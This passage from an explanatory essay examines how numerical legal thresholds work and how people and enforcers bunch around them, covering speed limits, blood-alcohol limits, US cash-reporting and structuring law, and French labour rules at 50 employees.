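Suppose traffic on a road averages 64 mph and the road has 100 fatal crashes over some long period. The model predicts 106.4 fatal crashes at an average of 65 mph and 113.1 at 66 mph. If the posted limit is 65, going from 64 to 65 adds 6.4 crashes and going from 65 to 66 adds 6.7, so risk rises smoothly through the limit and only the legal treatment changes abruptly.

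*Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (2018) combines studies based on data from after 2000 and finds that the relationship is still strong, and is the same for a single driver as for traffic as a whole. By the formula above, slowing from 66 mph to 64 therefore cuts a driver's risk of a fatal crash by about 12 per cent, and so does slowing from 64 to 62, although only the driver going 66 was breaking the law.

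The exponent of 4 is an approximation. *The power model of the relationship between speed and road safety*, a review of 115 studies, found smaller effects in towns than on rural roads. In a later analysis, Rune Elvik of the Institute of Transport Economics in Oslo found that the effect also depends on the starting speed. These corrections change the slope of the curve, but it still has no sudden jump at any posted limit.

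### Montana's return to a number

From 1955 to 1974, Montana required daytime drivers only to keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed, according to 930 KMPT's *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*. A national limit of 55 mph then applied until Congress repealed it in 1995, and Montana went back to its old standard.

On a Sunday morning in March 1996, Rudy Stanko overtook a highway patrol officer, Kenneth Breidenbach, and drove on at 85 mph. Breidenbach followed at the same speed for about eight miles, then gave him a ticket. The road was dry and nearly empty, and Stanko's Camaro was almost new. But the road was also narrow and hilly, with curves, frost bumps and no shoulders. Two juries in turn convicted Stanko, who argued that the law was too vague to be constitutional.

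Breidenbach believed that 85 mph was unreasonable there but offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. When the state's Supreme Court asked the Attorney General, he replied, "I cannot give you a number". He confirmed that about 190 officers patrolled the roads without guidelines on the exact speed at which a driver broke the law. He also could not tell one of the judges what speed would certainly be legal for a new car on a clear day with light traffic.

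In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court struck down the speed standard by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that an ordinary driver could not know at what speed driving became a crime. They also objected that the legislature had left individual officers, judges and juries to decide how fast was too fast, which was a basic question of policy. The statute listed factors to consider, including traffic, brakes and the width of the road, but gave no guidance on how to weigh them.

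Chief Justice Turnage replied that the provision had been law for 43 years and that drivers had apparently understood it. But for 21 of those years the national limit had also given drivers a number, which weakens his point. Justice Regnier, also dissenting, had a better argument, because a standard can be unclear in borderline cases and still clearly forbid some conduct. He thought Stanko's case was not borderline. Breidenbach had testified that a car doing 85 could not have stopped for an obstruction just over the crest of a hill, and ranchers used side roads in the area to take hay to their cattle.

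The ruling did not affect Montana's laws against careless and reckless driving, which are also standards and are hardly more exact. The majority distinguished those laws because they punish people who lose control or endanger others, whereas Stanko was convicted for his speed alone. To punish speed alone, the state had to give drivers a numerical limit.

The legislature adopted numerical limits the following year. Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions*, a later version of the statute, sets limits of 70 mph by day and 65 by night on ordinary highways, and 25 in urban districts. It lets drivers go 10 mph faster while overtaking on a two-lane road. It also keeps the state's old standard, requiring drivers to travel at a "reasonable and prudent" speed even below the maximum.

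Crash data cannot settle whether the standard was more dangerous than a numerical limit, because the standard was in force for little more than three years after the repeal, in a state with a small population. In a state that expected 200 road deaths a year, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 14 (the square root of 200), so a real increase of 20 deaths (10 per cent) would be hard to tell from an unlucky year. Simply comparing the years before and after a change would also mix its effect with the effects of weather, traffic and safer cars.

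Speeds are easier to study than deaths because every passing car provides a measurement. In 2006, Retting and Teoh (2008), in *Traffic speeds on interstates and freeways 10 years after repeal*, surveyed speeds at 26 places in Montana and four other states where speeds had been on record since 1996. A comparison like this can show whether Montana's drivers changed speed more than drivers elsewhere after the numeric limit returned, but it cannot show how many deaths the change prevented or caused.

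### Tolerance bands

Police seldom enforce a numerical limit at exactly that number. For the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces across the UK, Hatton (2025), in *Guidance on the Enforcement and Disposal of Speeding Offences*, publishes the speeds at which officers should normally act. Four rows of his table show the pattern (all figures in mph):

| Posted limit | Limit plus allowance for device error | Course or fixed penalty from | Court summons from |
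|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 24 | 35 |
| 30 | 32 | 35 | 50 |
| 50 | 52 | 57 | 76 |
| 70 | 73 | 79 | 96 |

Enforcement begins at the limit plus 10 per cent plus 2 mph. Measurement error explains at most half of this margin, and the rest is a choice about which offences are worth pursuing. At a limit of 30 mph, approved devices are allowed to read up to 2 mph too high, but enforcement begins 5 mph above the limit. At 70 mph, the allowed error is 3 mph and the margin is 9 mph.

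Hatton acknowledges that publishing these thresholds has created a "pseudo speed limit", since many drivers now understand that they can do almost 35 in a 30 zone without penalty. He defends the table as a way to keep forces consistent. Cameras detect most speeding offences and need a fixed threshold because they cannot assess the circumstances of each one. Officers may still prosecute below the threshold, for example near a school, but a driver who has read the table will not expect it.

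In *Road enforcement must be proportionate*, Bangham describes the same problem from a chief constable's position. He told a conference that police could act against anyone over the limit, and the press reported that they would pursue drivers for exceeding it by a single mile an hour. He then had to explain that doing so would be neither proportionate nor achievable, but that drivers should not count on a buffer. The two statements are consistent, but they leave a driver unsure what will happen at 33 mph.

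Other forces have tried to avoid creating a second limit. The Police Service of Northern Ireland (2025) refused in December 2025 to disclose its thresholds. Secrecy makes the real threshold work a little like a standard, because drivers who don't know the threshold have a reason to stay closer to the posted limit. It also prevents the public from checking whether officers treat people alike. NZ Police say they make no allowance for measurement uncertainty when they enforce a limit, and that the notice must show the speed the device recorded.

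### Officers who write tickets below the jump

A tolerance band applies to every driver, but individual officers can also decide which side of a line a particular driver falls on. A study of the Florida Highway Patrol shows that they often do. In Florida, the fine for speeding rises by $75 when the recorded speed reaches 10 mph over the limit. Nearly a third of speeding tickets record exactly 9 mph over, while fewer than one in a hundred record 8 or 10.

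Goncalves and Mello (2021), in *A Few Bad Apples*, used this bunching to measure leniency. A 2017 draft covered about a million tickets that some 1,300 officers wrote between 2005 and 2015, according to Conversable Economist's *Leniency in Speeding Tickets* (2017). Drivers could not have produced the pattern themselves, because many who aimed to stay below the jump would have missed by a mile or two per hour and appeared at 8 or 7. Officers who patrolled the same areas on the same shifts also differed widely in how often they wrote 9. Officers probably stopped some drivers at higher speeds and wrote down 9 as a favour.

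White drivers received this discount more often. Econofact's *Is there evidence of racial disparities in traffic stops in Florida?* (2021) reports that 34 per cent of white drivers' tickets were for 9 mph over, compared with 25 per cent for minority drivers. These shares could mislead if one group drove faster, since an officer may be less willing to reduce 25 mph over to 9 than to reduce 12 to 9. Tickets from officers who hardly ever give the discount can be used to check this, because they show roughly how fast each group was driving. Goncalves and Mello conclude that minority drivers were less likely to get a discount, and estimate that 42 per cent of officers discriminated. They also calculate that moving officers between locations according to their leniency would reduce the overall gap.

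Here the enforcers produced the bunching, which economists usually read as a response by the people a rule covers. The patrol's records are therefore poor evidence of how fast Floridians drive or whether the 10 mph step deters speeding. If the fine instead rose by a few dollars for each mile an hour, as it would under Kolber's smoother laws, changing a 10 to a 9 would save the driver very little, and an officer who wanted to do a larger favour would have to falsify the speed by more.

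### The national limit and its repeal

Congress adopted the 55 mph national limit in 1974 to save fuel during an oil embargo. Like the knights' age of 21, the limit outlasted its original reason. Deaths fell by almost 17 per cent in the first year, public health researcher Lee Friedman notes in Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Speed Control Law Repeal Costs Lives* (2009). The limit was probably not the only cause, because expensive and scarce petrol also discouraged driving. But a small drop in speed could produce a fall of that size. In the power model, fatal crashes fall by 17 per cent when average speed falls by less than 5 per cent, for example from 60 mph to about 57.

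Congress relaxed the limit in 1987 and repealed it in 1995. Every state then raised its limits on rural interstates, and many raised them on other roads too. Friedman, Hedeker and Richter (2009), in *Long-term effects of repealing the national maximum speed limit*, modelled deaths on all types of road from 1995 to 2005 and attributed a 3.2 per cent increase, or 12,545 deaths, to the higher limits. Early evaluations had reported increases of 9 to 17 per cent, but almost all the published work covered only the first one to three years. Such estimates depend on how well the model accounts for other changes over the decade, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size. Still, 3.2 per cent is plausible, because the power model predicts that increase from a rise of only 0.8 per cent in average speed, or about half a mile an hour at 60.

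### Limits that most drivers exceed

If most drivers on a road exceed the limit, the limit seems to have failed. FHWA gives this view some support, warning that limits below the median speed tend to encourage excessive violations. Hatton's pseudo speed limit suggests that drivers can also learn to ignore the posted number and follow the one that police enforce.

But the pseudo limit depends on the posted one. Raising a British limit from 60 to 70 moves the start of normal enforcement from 68 to 79, and Florida calculates its fines from the posted limit. The American repeal is stronger evidence that posted limits still influence drivers. Friedman and colleagues found that deaths increased after limits were raised, which should not have happened if the old limits had stopped affecting how people drove.

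The share of drivers who break a speed limit is a poor measure of its effect, because lowering a limit can increase that share and still save lives. In a hypothetical example, speeds on a road with a 60 mph limit follow a bell curve with an average of 62 mph and a standard deviation of 6 mph, so about 63 per cent of drivers are speeding. The authorities lower the limit to 55 mph, and the average speed falls to 59 mph. Now 75 per cent of drivers are speeding, but the power model predicts 18 per cent fewer fatal crashes.

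Even if a speed limit slows drivers down, it causes a serious problem when three-quarters of them exceed it. Police cannot stop them all, so each officer has to choose whom to stop and what speed to record.

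## Blood-alcohol limits for drivers

Many countries make it a crime to drive at or above an exact blood alcohol concentration (BAC), the weight of alcohol in a given volume of blood. The usual limit in the United States is 0.08, which means 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres of blood. These limits apply even though an ordinary car shows drivers their speed but not their BAC.

### From a standard to a reading

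California's first drink-driving law, in 1913, banned any "intoxicated person" from driving. Later versions banned driving "under the influence", and courts asked whether alcohol had appreciably reduced the driver's ability to handle a car as a careful, sober person would. Officers had to apply this standard by judging the driver's behavior and performance on simple roadside tests. Breath-testing machines, which appeared in the 1950s, let police measure the driver's alcohol level instead.

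Mosk (1983), in *Burg v. Municipal Court*, describes how California adopted its 0.10 limit in two steps. In 1969 the legislature told courts to presume that a driver with a BAC of 0.10 or more was under the influence. By 1972, 47 states had similar laws. But a defendant with any reading could still escape conviction by raising a doubt about whether he was under the influence. In 1981 the legislature therefore made it a crime to drive with a BAC of 0.10 or more. Lawyers call this a per se offence because the prosecutor does not have to prove that alcohol affected the driver.

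The prosecutor must still prove that the driver was over the limit while driving, not just later at the police station, and the defendant can challenge the accuracy of the test. California also kept the older offence of driving while impaired by alcohol, so a driver below the limit can still be guilty.

Breath machines raised a further problem. They convert the alcohol in a breath sample to a blood level at a fixed ratio, but the true ratio varies between people, and some drivers offered evidence that their own ratio was unusual. Breath alcohol was a proxy for blood alcohol, which was itself a proxy for impairment. California responded by rewriting the offence to cover a set amount of alcohol in the breath as well as in the blood, which made it illegal to exceed the breath limit whatever the driver's blood level. In *People v. Bransford*, the Supreme Court of California then upheld the exclusion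 of evidence about drivers' individual ratios.

### How crash risk rises

The first large study of how alcohol affects crash risk took place in Grand Rapids, Michigan. Robert Borkenstein, who had invented the Breathalyzer, compared drivers in crashes with drivers passing the same locations, and published the results in 1964. Drivers with a BAC of 0.10 were roughly six times as likely to cause a crash as sober drivers, and those at 0.15 about 25 times as likely. Drivers with very low readings seemed slightly safer than sober ones, probably because the two groups differed in age and drinking habits.

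A 2009 study in Long Beach, California, and Fort Lauderdale, Florida, adjusted its curve for distortions of this kind. *Evaluation of Utah's .05 BAC Per Se Law* (Thomas, Blomberg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the study found a driver at 0.05 to be 1.38 times as likely to crash as a sober driver, and a driver at 0.08 to be 2.69 times as likely, with the risk climbing more steeply after that. Between 0.05 and 0.08, the risk therefore grows by about 25 per cent for each extra 0.01. At that rate, going from 0.079 to 0.080 raises the risk by only about 2 per cent, but under a 0.08 limit it makes driving an offence.

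Medical evidence does not establish a single limit either, because alcohol impairs different abilities at different levels. According to an expert whose evidence Mosk cites, drivers start to react more slowly at 0.04, to misjudge distances and speeds at 0.08, and to lose coordination and memory at 0.10. A legislature could defend any of these as the point where drivers become unsafe.

### From 0.15 to 0.05

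Hansen (2015), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, records that early American state laws required a BAC of at least 0.15 for a drunk-driving offense, that 0.10 became the common limit in the 1980s, and that 0.08 replaced it in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Utah was the first state to lower its limit from 0.10 to 0.08, in 1983. In 2000 Congress voted, as it had for the drinking age, to withhold highway money from states that didn't comply, this time those without a 0.08 limit by 2004. Every state adopted the limit. In 2017 Utah also became the first state to pass a limit of 0.05.

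Legislatures made each reduction because drivers just under the existing limit were still more dangerous than sober ones. The same reason would justify the next reduction, which suggests the limit could keep falling. But the reason gets weaker as the limit falls, because each further cut bans driving that is less dangerous. A driver at 0.08 has 169 per cent more risk than a sober driver, while one at 0.05 has 38 per cent more. Legislatures have also set separate limits for some groups instead of lowering the limit for everybody. In Washington State the limit is 0.02 for drivers under 21 and 0.04 for commercial drivers.

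### What a driver can know about his own level

In the 1930s the Swedish chemist Erik Widmark developed a formula that forensic scientists still use to estimate BAC:

BAC = A ÷ (10 × r × W) − (β × t)

Here A is the mass of alcohol drunk, in grams, W is body weight in kilograms, and r is a factor for how much of the body the alcohol spreads through. β is the hourly rate at which the body removes alcohol, and t is the number of hours since drinking began. Dividing by 10 converts grams per kilogram to a percentage.

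Suppose an 80 kg man drinks 56 g of alcohol (four standard American drinks) and starts driving two hours after his first drink. His Widmark factor is 0.68, and his BAC falls by 0.015 an hour.

1. Multiplying 80 by 0.68 gives 54.4 kg.
2. Dividing 56 g by 54.4 kg gives 1.03 g per kg, or a BAC of 0.103.
3. Over two hours his body removes 2 × 0.015 = 0.030.
4. His BAC is therefore about 0.073.

He can legally drive where the limit is 0.08, but in Utah he would have to wait about another hour and a half. If he had stopped at three drinks, the formula would put him at 0.047, just below Utah's limit. For him, the difference between the two limits is slightly more than one drink.

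These results depend on average values that may not fit him. The same four drinks leave him at 0.097 with a factor of 0.60 and a removal rate of 0.010, but at 0.053 with a factor of 0.75 and a rate of 0.020. He is unlikely to know his own factor or rate, and he may not know how much alcohol the bartender poured.

Richard Burg challenged California's per se law as unconstitutional after police arrested him in March 1982 and a test showed a BAC of 0.23. He argued that the law did not give people fair notice of what it banned, because nobody can feel the difference between a legal 0.09 and an illegal 0.10. Mosk nicknamed this argument "void for preciseness", since Burg was complaining that the number was too exact for a driver to use. Rudy Stanko later made the opposite complaint about Montana's speed law, which had no number.

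Mosk, writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court, agreed that drivers probably could not sense the difference but upheld the law. A criminal law has to guide the police as well as the public, and an exact figure leaves officers no discretion. If exactness also made a law unfair to the public, no law based on scientific measurement could meet both requirements. Fair notice means only that ordinary people can understand what the law forbids. Anyone near 0.10 knows he has been drinking and can decide not to drive. Mosk also quoted an earlier opinion in which Justice Holmes wrote that people's fate under the law often depends on "estimating rightly" some matter of degree.

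Mosk added that drivers could consult free charts. The state's handbook warned that a 160-pound person could reach 0.10 with "as few as three or four" drinks in an hour. Widmark's formula, with the same average values as before, gives 0.070 for three drinks and 0.098 for four, so the handbook's warning was cautious.

Burg was at more than twice the limit, so he had a weak case for complaining about a difference of one hundredth. The man with four drinks has a stronger case, but Mosk's answer applies to him too, because he can avoid the risk by taking a taxi. That answer would be less convincing if people had good reasons to act close to the line and no easy way to stay clear of it.

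Police apply the limit as a rule, but to a driver it feels more like a standard. He knows that one drink is probably safe and six are not, but he has to guess about the amounts in between. So even Kennedy's calculating wrongdoer cannot drink exactly as much as the law permits.

### The test for bunching

Hansen's study of Washington State provides evidence on whether drivers manage to stay just under the limit. He obtained records of 512,964 breath tests from 1995 to 2011 and mainly used those from 1999 to 2007 on drivers aged 21 or over. In that period, driving with a BAC of 0.08 or more was an offence, and a BAC above 0.15 made it an aggravated one. For a first offence, exceeding 0.15 raised the minimum jail term from 24 to 48 hours and the loss of the driving licence from 90 days to a year.

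Drivers therefore had good reasons to stay below both thresholds, but their readings did not bunch just below either one. A standard test for a break in the distribution gave a p-value of 0.59 at 0.08 and 0.38 at 0.15. If drivers had no control over which side they fell on, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one at 0.08 in 59 per cent of samples. A second test, designed for rounded data, also found no break. Drivers on either side of each threshold were alike in age, sex, race, previous tests and whether they had just had an accident.

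Hansen gives several reasons why drivers cannot aim for a BAC of 0.079. A person's BAC depends on how fast he drinks, what he has eaten, how hydrated he is and how quickly his body processes alcohol. Personal breath testers are less reliable than police machines, and even those vary slightly, so Washington takes two readings and uses the lower one. The machines also record BAC to three decimal places, and no one can plan their drinking that precisely.

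The police did not cause bunching in the readings either, unlike the Florida officers who recorded speeds as 9 mph over the limit as a favour to drivers. An officer who takes a reading from a machine has less opportunity to round it down.

Drivers may still heed the limit even though the test results show no bunching. People who took a taxi or stopped after one drink seldom appear in the records, because the police mostly test drivers they suspect. The records also show that 16.7 per cent of drivers refused the test. Hansen found that the drivers who took it had not controlled which side of the limit they fell on.

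### What crossing the line does to a driver

Since drivers fall just above rather than just below the limit by chance, Hansen could use the same regression discontinuity design as the studies of 18th and 21st birthdays. He counted drivers as reoffending if, within four years, the police tested them again for drunk driving or they refused a test.

Of the drivers who tested just below the 0.08 limit, 10.3 per cent reoffended. Crossing the limit lowered this rate by about 2 percentage points, or 17 per cent. The fall was larger, about 25 per cent, among drivers with a previous test on record. Crossing 0.15 lowered reoffending by a further percentage point, or 9 per cent.

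Hansen considered three explanations for the fall in reoffending. The first was that drivers without a licence had less chance to reoffend. However, the biggest fall at 0.08 came between 91 days and a year after the test, when most 90-day suspensions had ended. The second was that treatment had reduced their drinking, but he found no drop in assaults, domestic violence or other crimes in which police tested the suspect for alcohol. That evidence was weak because such cases were rare in his data. He concluded that the third explanation, deterrence, was the main cause, though he could not rule out the other two.

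The result at 0.15 is harder to explain by drivers weighing future penalties. In Washington, a second offence carried the same penalties whether the first had been ordinary or aggravated, so a driver caught at 0.151 had little more to fear next time than one caught at 0.149. Drivers just above 0.15 still reoffended less than those just below it, apparently because they had experienced a harsher punishment.

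Many drivers below the limit were still punished. In court records that Hansen linked to the tests, 69 per cent of drivers at 0.079 paid some fine, and crossing the limit raised that share by about 16 percentage points. Police and prosecutors can use other charges, such as negligent driving, so the jump in punishment at 0.08 is smaller than one would expect from the statute.

### Utah and Scotland

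Hansen's results concern people whom the police have already caught, so they don't show whether a lower limit prevents crashes across a whole population. Utah and Scotland both cut the limit from 0.08 to 0.05, and the evidence from the two places conflicts on that question.

Utah passed its law in March 2017, and it took effect on 30 December 2018. Thomas and colleagues, in a study for the federal road safety agency, compared monthly crash data with a projection from earlier years:

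| Measure | Between passage and start (21 months) | First year in force |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes per mile driven | −11.5% | −9.6% |
| Crashes per mile with a driver at 0.05 or more | −24.0% | −14.7% (could be chance) |
| Share of crash drivers whom police suspected of drinking | −3.7% (could be chance) | −12.5% |
| Share of crash drivers at 0.15 or more | −24.1% | −22.5% |

They also found that fatal crashes per mile fell by 19.8 per cent between 2016 and 2019, compared with 5.6 per cent in the rest of the country. Arrests did not surge, though opponents had feared they would, and alcohol sales and tourism kept growing.

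Much of the improvement came before the law took effect. Thomas and colleagues suggest that publicity about the bill made people more careful, and in a 2018 survey 26.6 per cent of drinkers wrongly believed that the new limit already applied. This could explain a fall in the number of drunk drivers, but it is less likely to explain a fall of over a tenth in all crashes, since most crashes do not involve alcohol. Some other change was probably making Utah's roads safer at the same time.

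The fall in the share of drivers suspected of drinking is better evidence that the law worked, because it accounts for a general decline in crashes and appeared only once the law was in force. The figures based on BAC readings are less reliable, since 97 per cent of drivers in crashes had no BAC on record. The number of fatal crashes was also small. It fell from 259 to 225, and the difference between two such years would have a standard deviation of about 22 from chance alone.

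Scotland lowered its limit on 5 December 2014. Haghpanahan, Lewsey and colleagues (2019), in *An evaluation of the effects of lowering blood alcohol concentration limits*, compared weekly accident rates there from 2013 to 2016 with those in England and Wales, where the limit stayed at 0.08. After the change, Scotland's rate rose by an estimated 1 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval −6 to +8 per cent), and by 7 per cent relative to England and Wales. The results were similar for serious and fatal accidents and for single-vehicle accidents at night, which more often involve alcohol.

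A lower limit is unlikely to have caused accidents, so the relative rise suggests that the trends in the two places differed for some other reason. That difference could also have hidden a modest benefit. The law had some effect on behaviour, since the alcohol sold per person in pubs and restaurants fell by 0.7 per cent. Sales in shops, which account for about three-quarters of the total, did not clearly change.

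Haghpanahan and colleagues think weak enforcement may explain the result. Scotland did not add police resources or introduce random breath testing, which lets officers test drivers they don't suspect of drinking. A study of 15 European countries supports this view. Limits of 0.05 or lower were linked with 7.4 per cent fewer deaths per distance driven, but when the researchers accounted for random testing, the figure fell to 4.3 per cent and could have been due to chance. But Queensland and New South Wales cut their limits to 0.05 before they began random testing, and fatal accidents fell by 18 per cent in Queensland and 8 per cent in New South Wales.

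Enforcement doesn't easily explain the difference between Utah and Scotland, because Utah ran no major campaign for the new limit. Its public safety department released a video called *Business as Usual*. But grants for police overtime on impaired driving had been growing for unrelated reasons, and alcohol arrests under those grants rose from 810 in 2016 to 1,126 in 2019, so Utah may have had more enforcement by coincidence.

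The Scottish study had the better design because it used a neighbouring population in its main analysis, whereas the Utah study made only simple comparisons with other states. Utah is also an unusual place to test a drinking law. It has strict rules on serving alcohol, and the Utah Department of Public Safety's *Report on Utah's 0.05 BAC Law* (2024) notes that the state's share of deaths from alcohol and drugs is below the national average. The two studies suggest that a lower limit can help, but that legislators should not count on a large fall in crashes from lowering the limit alone.

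### Proposals for a lower limit

The US National Transportation Safety Board has urged every state to adopt a 0.05 limit since 2013. Thomas and colleagues cite an estimate that this would save 1,790 lives a year. The University of Oregon's *Oregon study* reports that Hansen is more doubtful, because only about 800 deaths a year involve drivers between 0.05 and 0.08. Even preventing all of those deaths would save fewer than half of the 1,790 lives, so reaching the estimate would require heavier drinkers to change their habits too. Utah's figures for drivers at 0.15 or more suggest that they might, but so many readings are missing that this is weak support.

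*Punishment and Deterrence* (Hansen 2014), an earlier version of Hansen's study, argued for penalties that rise steadily with a driver's blood-alcohol content (BAC), because the drivers with the highest BACs are the most likely to kill someone. This is close to Kolber's case for smoother laws, and the testing machine already gives an exact reading. If legislators found a continuous scale too difficult politically, Hansen would accept several steps, like those many states use for speeding fines.

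Legislators in Delaware, Hawaii, New York, Oregon and Washington have also introduced bills for a 0.05 limit. Utah was the only state to have passed one when Thomas and colleagues reported in 2022. Washington's legislators considered the limit again in 2023 and 2025 but did not adopt it.

England and Wales have kept the limit of 0.08 that Parliament set in 1967. In January 2026 the British government proposed lowering it to Scotland's level and opened a public consultation. Scotland's experience is the closest evidence available, and it suggests ministers should decide how police will enforce the new limit before relying on it to save lives.

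## Cash reports at $10,000 and labour law at 50 employees

A bank customer can choose to the dollar how much cash to deposit, and an employer can decide whether to hire a fiftieth worker. Drivers can't control their blood alcohol that precisely, so their test results do not bunch just below 0.08.

Banks in the United States must report every cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Congress created this requirement in the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 because criminals were increasingly using banks to move money. The Act left the amount to the Treasury, which set it at $10,000 by regulation. The customer pays no tax or fee because of the report. A large cash sum is a proxy for drug dealing or tax evasion, but restaurants and gamblers handle large sums too.

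### How people split a payment

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino, which gave him a week to pay. When he returned with $100,000 in cash, an official explained that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque for the full debt without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. Banks also had to report large cash payments, so he bought eight cheques for $9,500 each from different banks and paid off $76,000 of the debt (*Ratzlaf v. United States*, U.S. Supreme Court, 1994).

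At some banks Ratzlaf and his wife asked for two cheques, one each. The staff told them this would require a report, and the couple cancelled. The report was required because of an aggregation rule in Treasury regulations. A bank must add together all the cash it knows one person has paid in, or has had paid in for him, during one business day, and it must do the same for cash paid out. Two cheques of $9,500 count as $19,000. The rule prevents the simplest kind of splitting, but a bank cannot add up deposits it doesn't know about at other banks, and the count starts again the next day.

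Congress dealt with those gaps in 1986 by making it an offence to "structure" a transaction, which means breaking it up to evade a bank's duty to report it. A Senate committee gave the example of someone who turns $18,000 in cash into two $9,000 cheques, at two banks or on two days. The maximum penalty was five years in prison and a fine of $250,000.

The offence depends on purpose. A café owner who took in $10,500 commits it if she deposits only $9,500 to avoid the report, but not if she deposits $9,500 because that is all she took in. This makes it risky to keep deposits just below the threshold on purpose, but it also means a court has to determine the depositor's purpose, which a numerical threshold normally makes unnecessary.

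Since 1996 banks have also had to file suspicious-activity reports. A bank must file one when transactions totalling $5,000 or more lead it to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules, or that the dealings have no apparent lawful purpose. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. This requirement backs up the fixed $10,000 threshold with a standard that relies on the bank's judgement, and repeated deposits of $9,500 are an obvious reason to file. A customer who splits his deposits to avoid a routine form may therefore prompt a report that describes his behaviour as suspicious.

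### *Ratzlaf* and the reply from Congress

Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the payment to avoid reports, but argued that he hadn't known splitting it was a crime. The statute punished only people who broke it "willfully". According to *Structuring*, part of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, courts of appeals had agreed that willfulness did not require knowledge of the ban until one of them disagreed in 1993.

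The Supreme Court sided with Ratzlaf by five votes to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". A depositor might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to keep a former spouse from learning about the money. People had long been free to stay under other thresholds. An 1862 law put a two-cent duty on cheques of $20 or more, and the Court said in 1873 that a careful person could lawfully pay with two cheques of $10. When Ginsburg wrote, many people gave a relative $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day, to stay within an annual exemption from gift tax.

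Justice Harry Blackmun replied for the dissenters that anyone guilty of structuring already knows that cash is regulated and sets out to keep information from the government. He thought the ruling would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. Ginsburg answered that juries could infer a defendant's knowledge from his conduct. The Treasury had proposed making banks tell customers about the ban, which would have supplied better evidence of that knowledge, but it withdrew the proposal in 1989.

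Congress took Blackmun's side in September 1994, when it amended the law so that a prosecutor must prove only that the defendant knew of the bank's duty to report and meant to evade it. Ginsburg had described a shopkeeper who brings $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. The government conceded in court that under its reading, which is now the law, she could be prosecuted unless she had a special exemption.

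### Seizures from lawful businesses

Such a shopkeeper also risked losing the money. As Ginsburg noted, the 1986 Act let the government bring a civil case to confiscate money involved in structuring, without proving that the owner acted wilfully. In one early case, an elderly woman who hid hundreds of thousands of dollars in her house gave someone a large sum in cash, which the recipient deposited in several steps. The trial judge ruled for the government without a trial. An appeal court reversed this in 1992 because a jury might believe that the recipient wanted to protect the woman's privacy and keep burglars away.

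The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) later used the power against many small businesses. Carole Hinders ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa and deposited her takings in amounts below $10,000. In 2013 the IRS seized her account, which held nearly $33,000. Prosecutors never charged her with a crime, and they dropped the case more than a year later. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring cases and reported that the money was lawful in about nine in ten of the cases whose files showed its source.

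These owners risked their working capital to avoid a report that the bank would have filled in and that a lawful business had no reason to fear. Drug dealers have far more reason to split deposits, but also more reason to learn how banks detect it, so a search for deposits just under $10,000 will tend to find careless people as well as criminals. The IRS announced in 2014 that it would generally stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, and Congress wrote a similar limit into law in 2019, though structuring lawful money is still a crime.

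### Half a century without an inflation adjustment

When Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, $10,000 was about a year's income for a typical American family. *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (McGuireWoods, 2025) equates that sum with nearly $80,000 in 2025, so prices have risen roughly eightfold. The threshold is still $10,000, which means that, without a vote to lower it, its real value has fallen to about $1,250 in 1970 dollars.

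This proxy drift has widened the rule's reach. A restaurant that banked $1,500 in cash each week in 1970 would now bank about $12,000 if its takings had only kept pace with prices, so its ordinary weekly deposit would trigger a report. The government therefore receives more reports about innocent people, which makes each report weaker evidence of crime. More honest traders also have a reason to consider splitting a deposit, which exposes them to the structuring offence.

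Two Republican senators, John Kennedy and Tim Scott, introduced the STREAMLINE Act in October 2025. It would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and the thresholds for suspicious-activity reports from $2,000 to $3,000 and from $5,000 to $10,000, with an adjustment for inflation every five years. The Treasury set the $10,000 figure by regulation and could have changed it the same way, but Senator Kennedy's office (2025), in *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape*, blames Congress for leaving the amounts unchanged for more than 50 years. Loudermilk's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) proposed the same increase to $30,000 in the House. The Senate bill was still in committee at the beginning of June 2026, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (*STREAMLINE Act*, 2025).

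The new figure of $30,000 is arbitrary too. It would restore only three-eighths of the threshold's original value, and it seems to be a round-number compromise. It would also help launderers, who could deposit $100,000 in four visits instead of ten without making a reportable deposit. The promise to adjust for inflation matters more than the figure itself, because it gives legislators a reason to raise the threshold as prices rise, but not faster than prices.

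### French labour law at 50 employees

France attaches many duties to the number of people a firm employs, and most of the heaviest ones start at 50 employees. In the years economists have studied most closely, a firm that reached 50 had to set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff. Dismissing ten or more workers at once also became more expensive. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) puts the direct cost for a typical firm at tens of thousands of euros.

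A worked example shows why such a jump could stop a firm from growing. Suppose each extra worker brings in €5,000 of profit a year and crossing the threshold costs €40,000 a year. For a firm that now has 49 workers, the yearly gain from growing to n workers is:

gain = 5,000 × (n − 49) − 40,000

| Workers | Extra profit | Cost of the duties | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | €5,000 | €40,000 | −€35,000 |
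| 53 | €20,000 | €40,000 | −€20,000 |
| 57 | €40,000 | €40,000 | €0 |
| 58 | €45,000 | €40,000 | €5,000 |

The firm gains only if it grows beyond 57. An owner who could find work for 55 people would do better to stay at 49, but one who expects to need 80 will cross the threshold without much hesitation. If the duties instead cost €4,000 for each worker above 49, every new worker would still add €1,000 and the firm would have no reason to stop at 49. A firm of 59 would then pay the same €40,000 as under the notch.

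### How economists measure bunching

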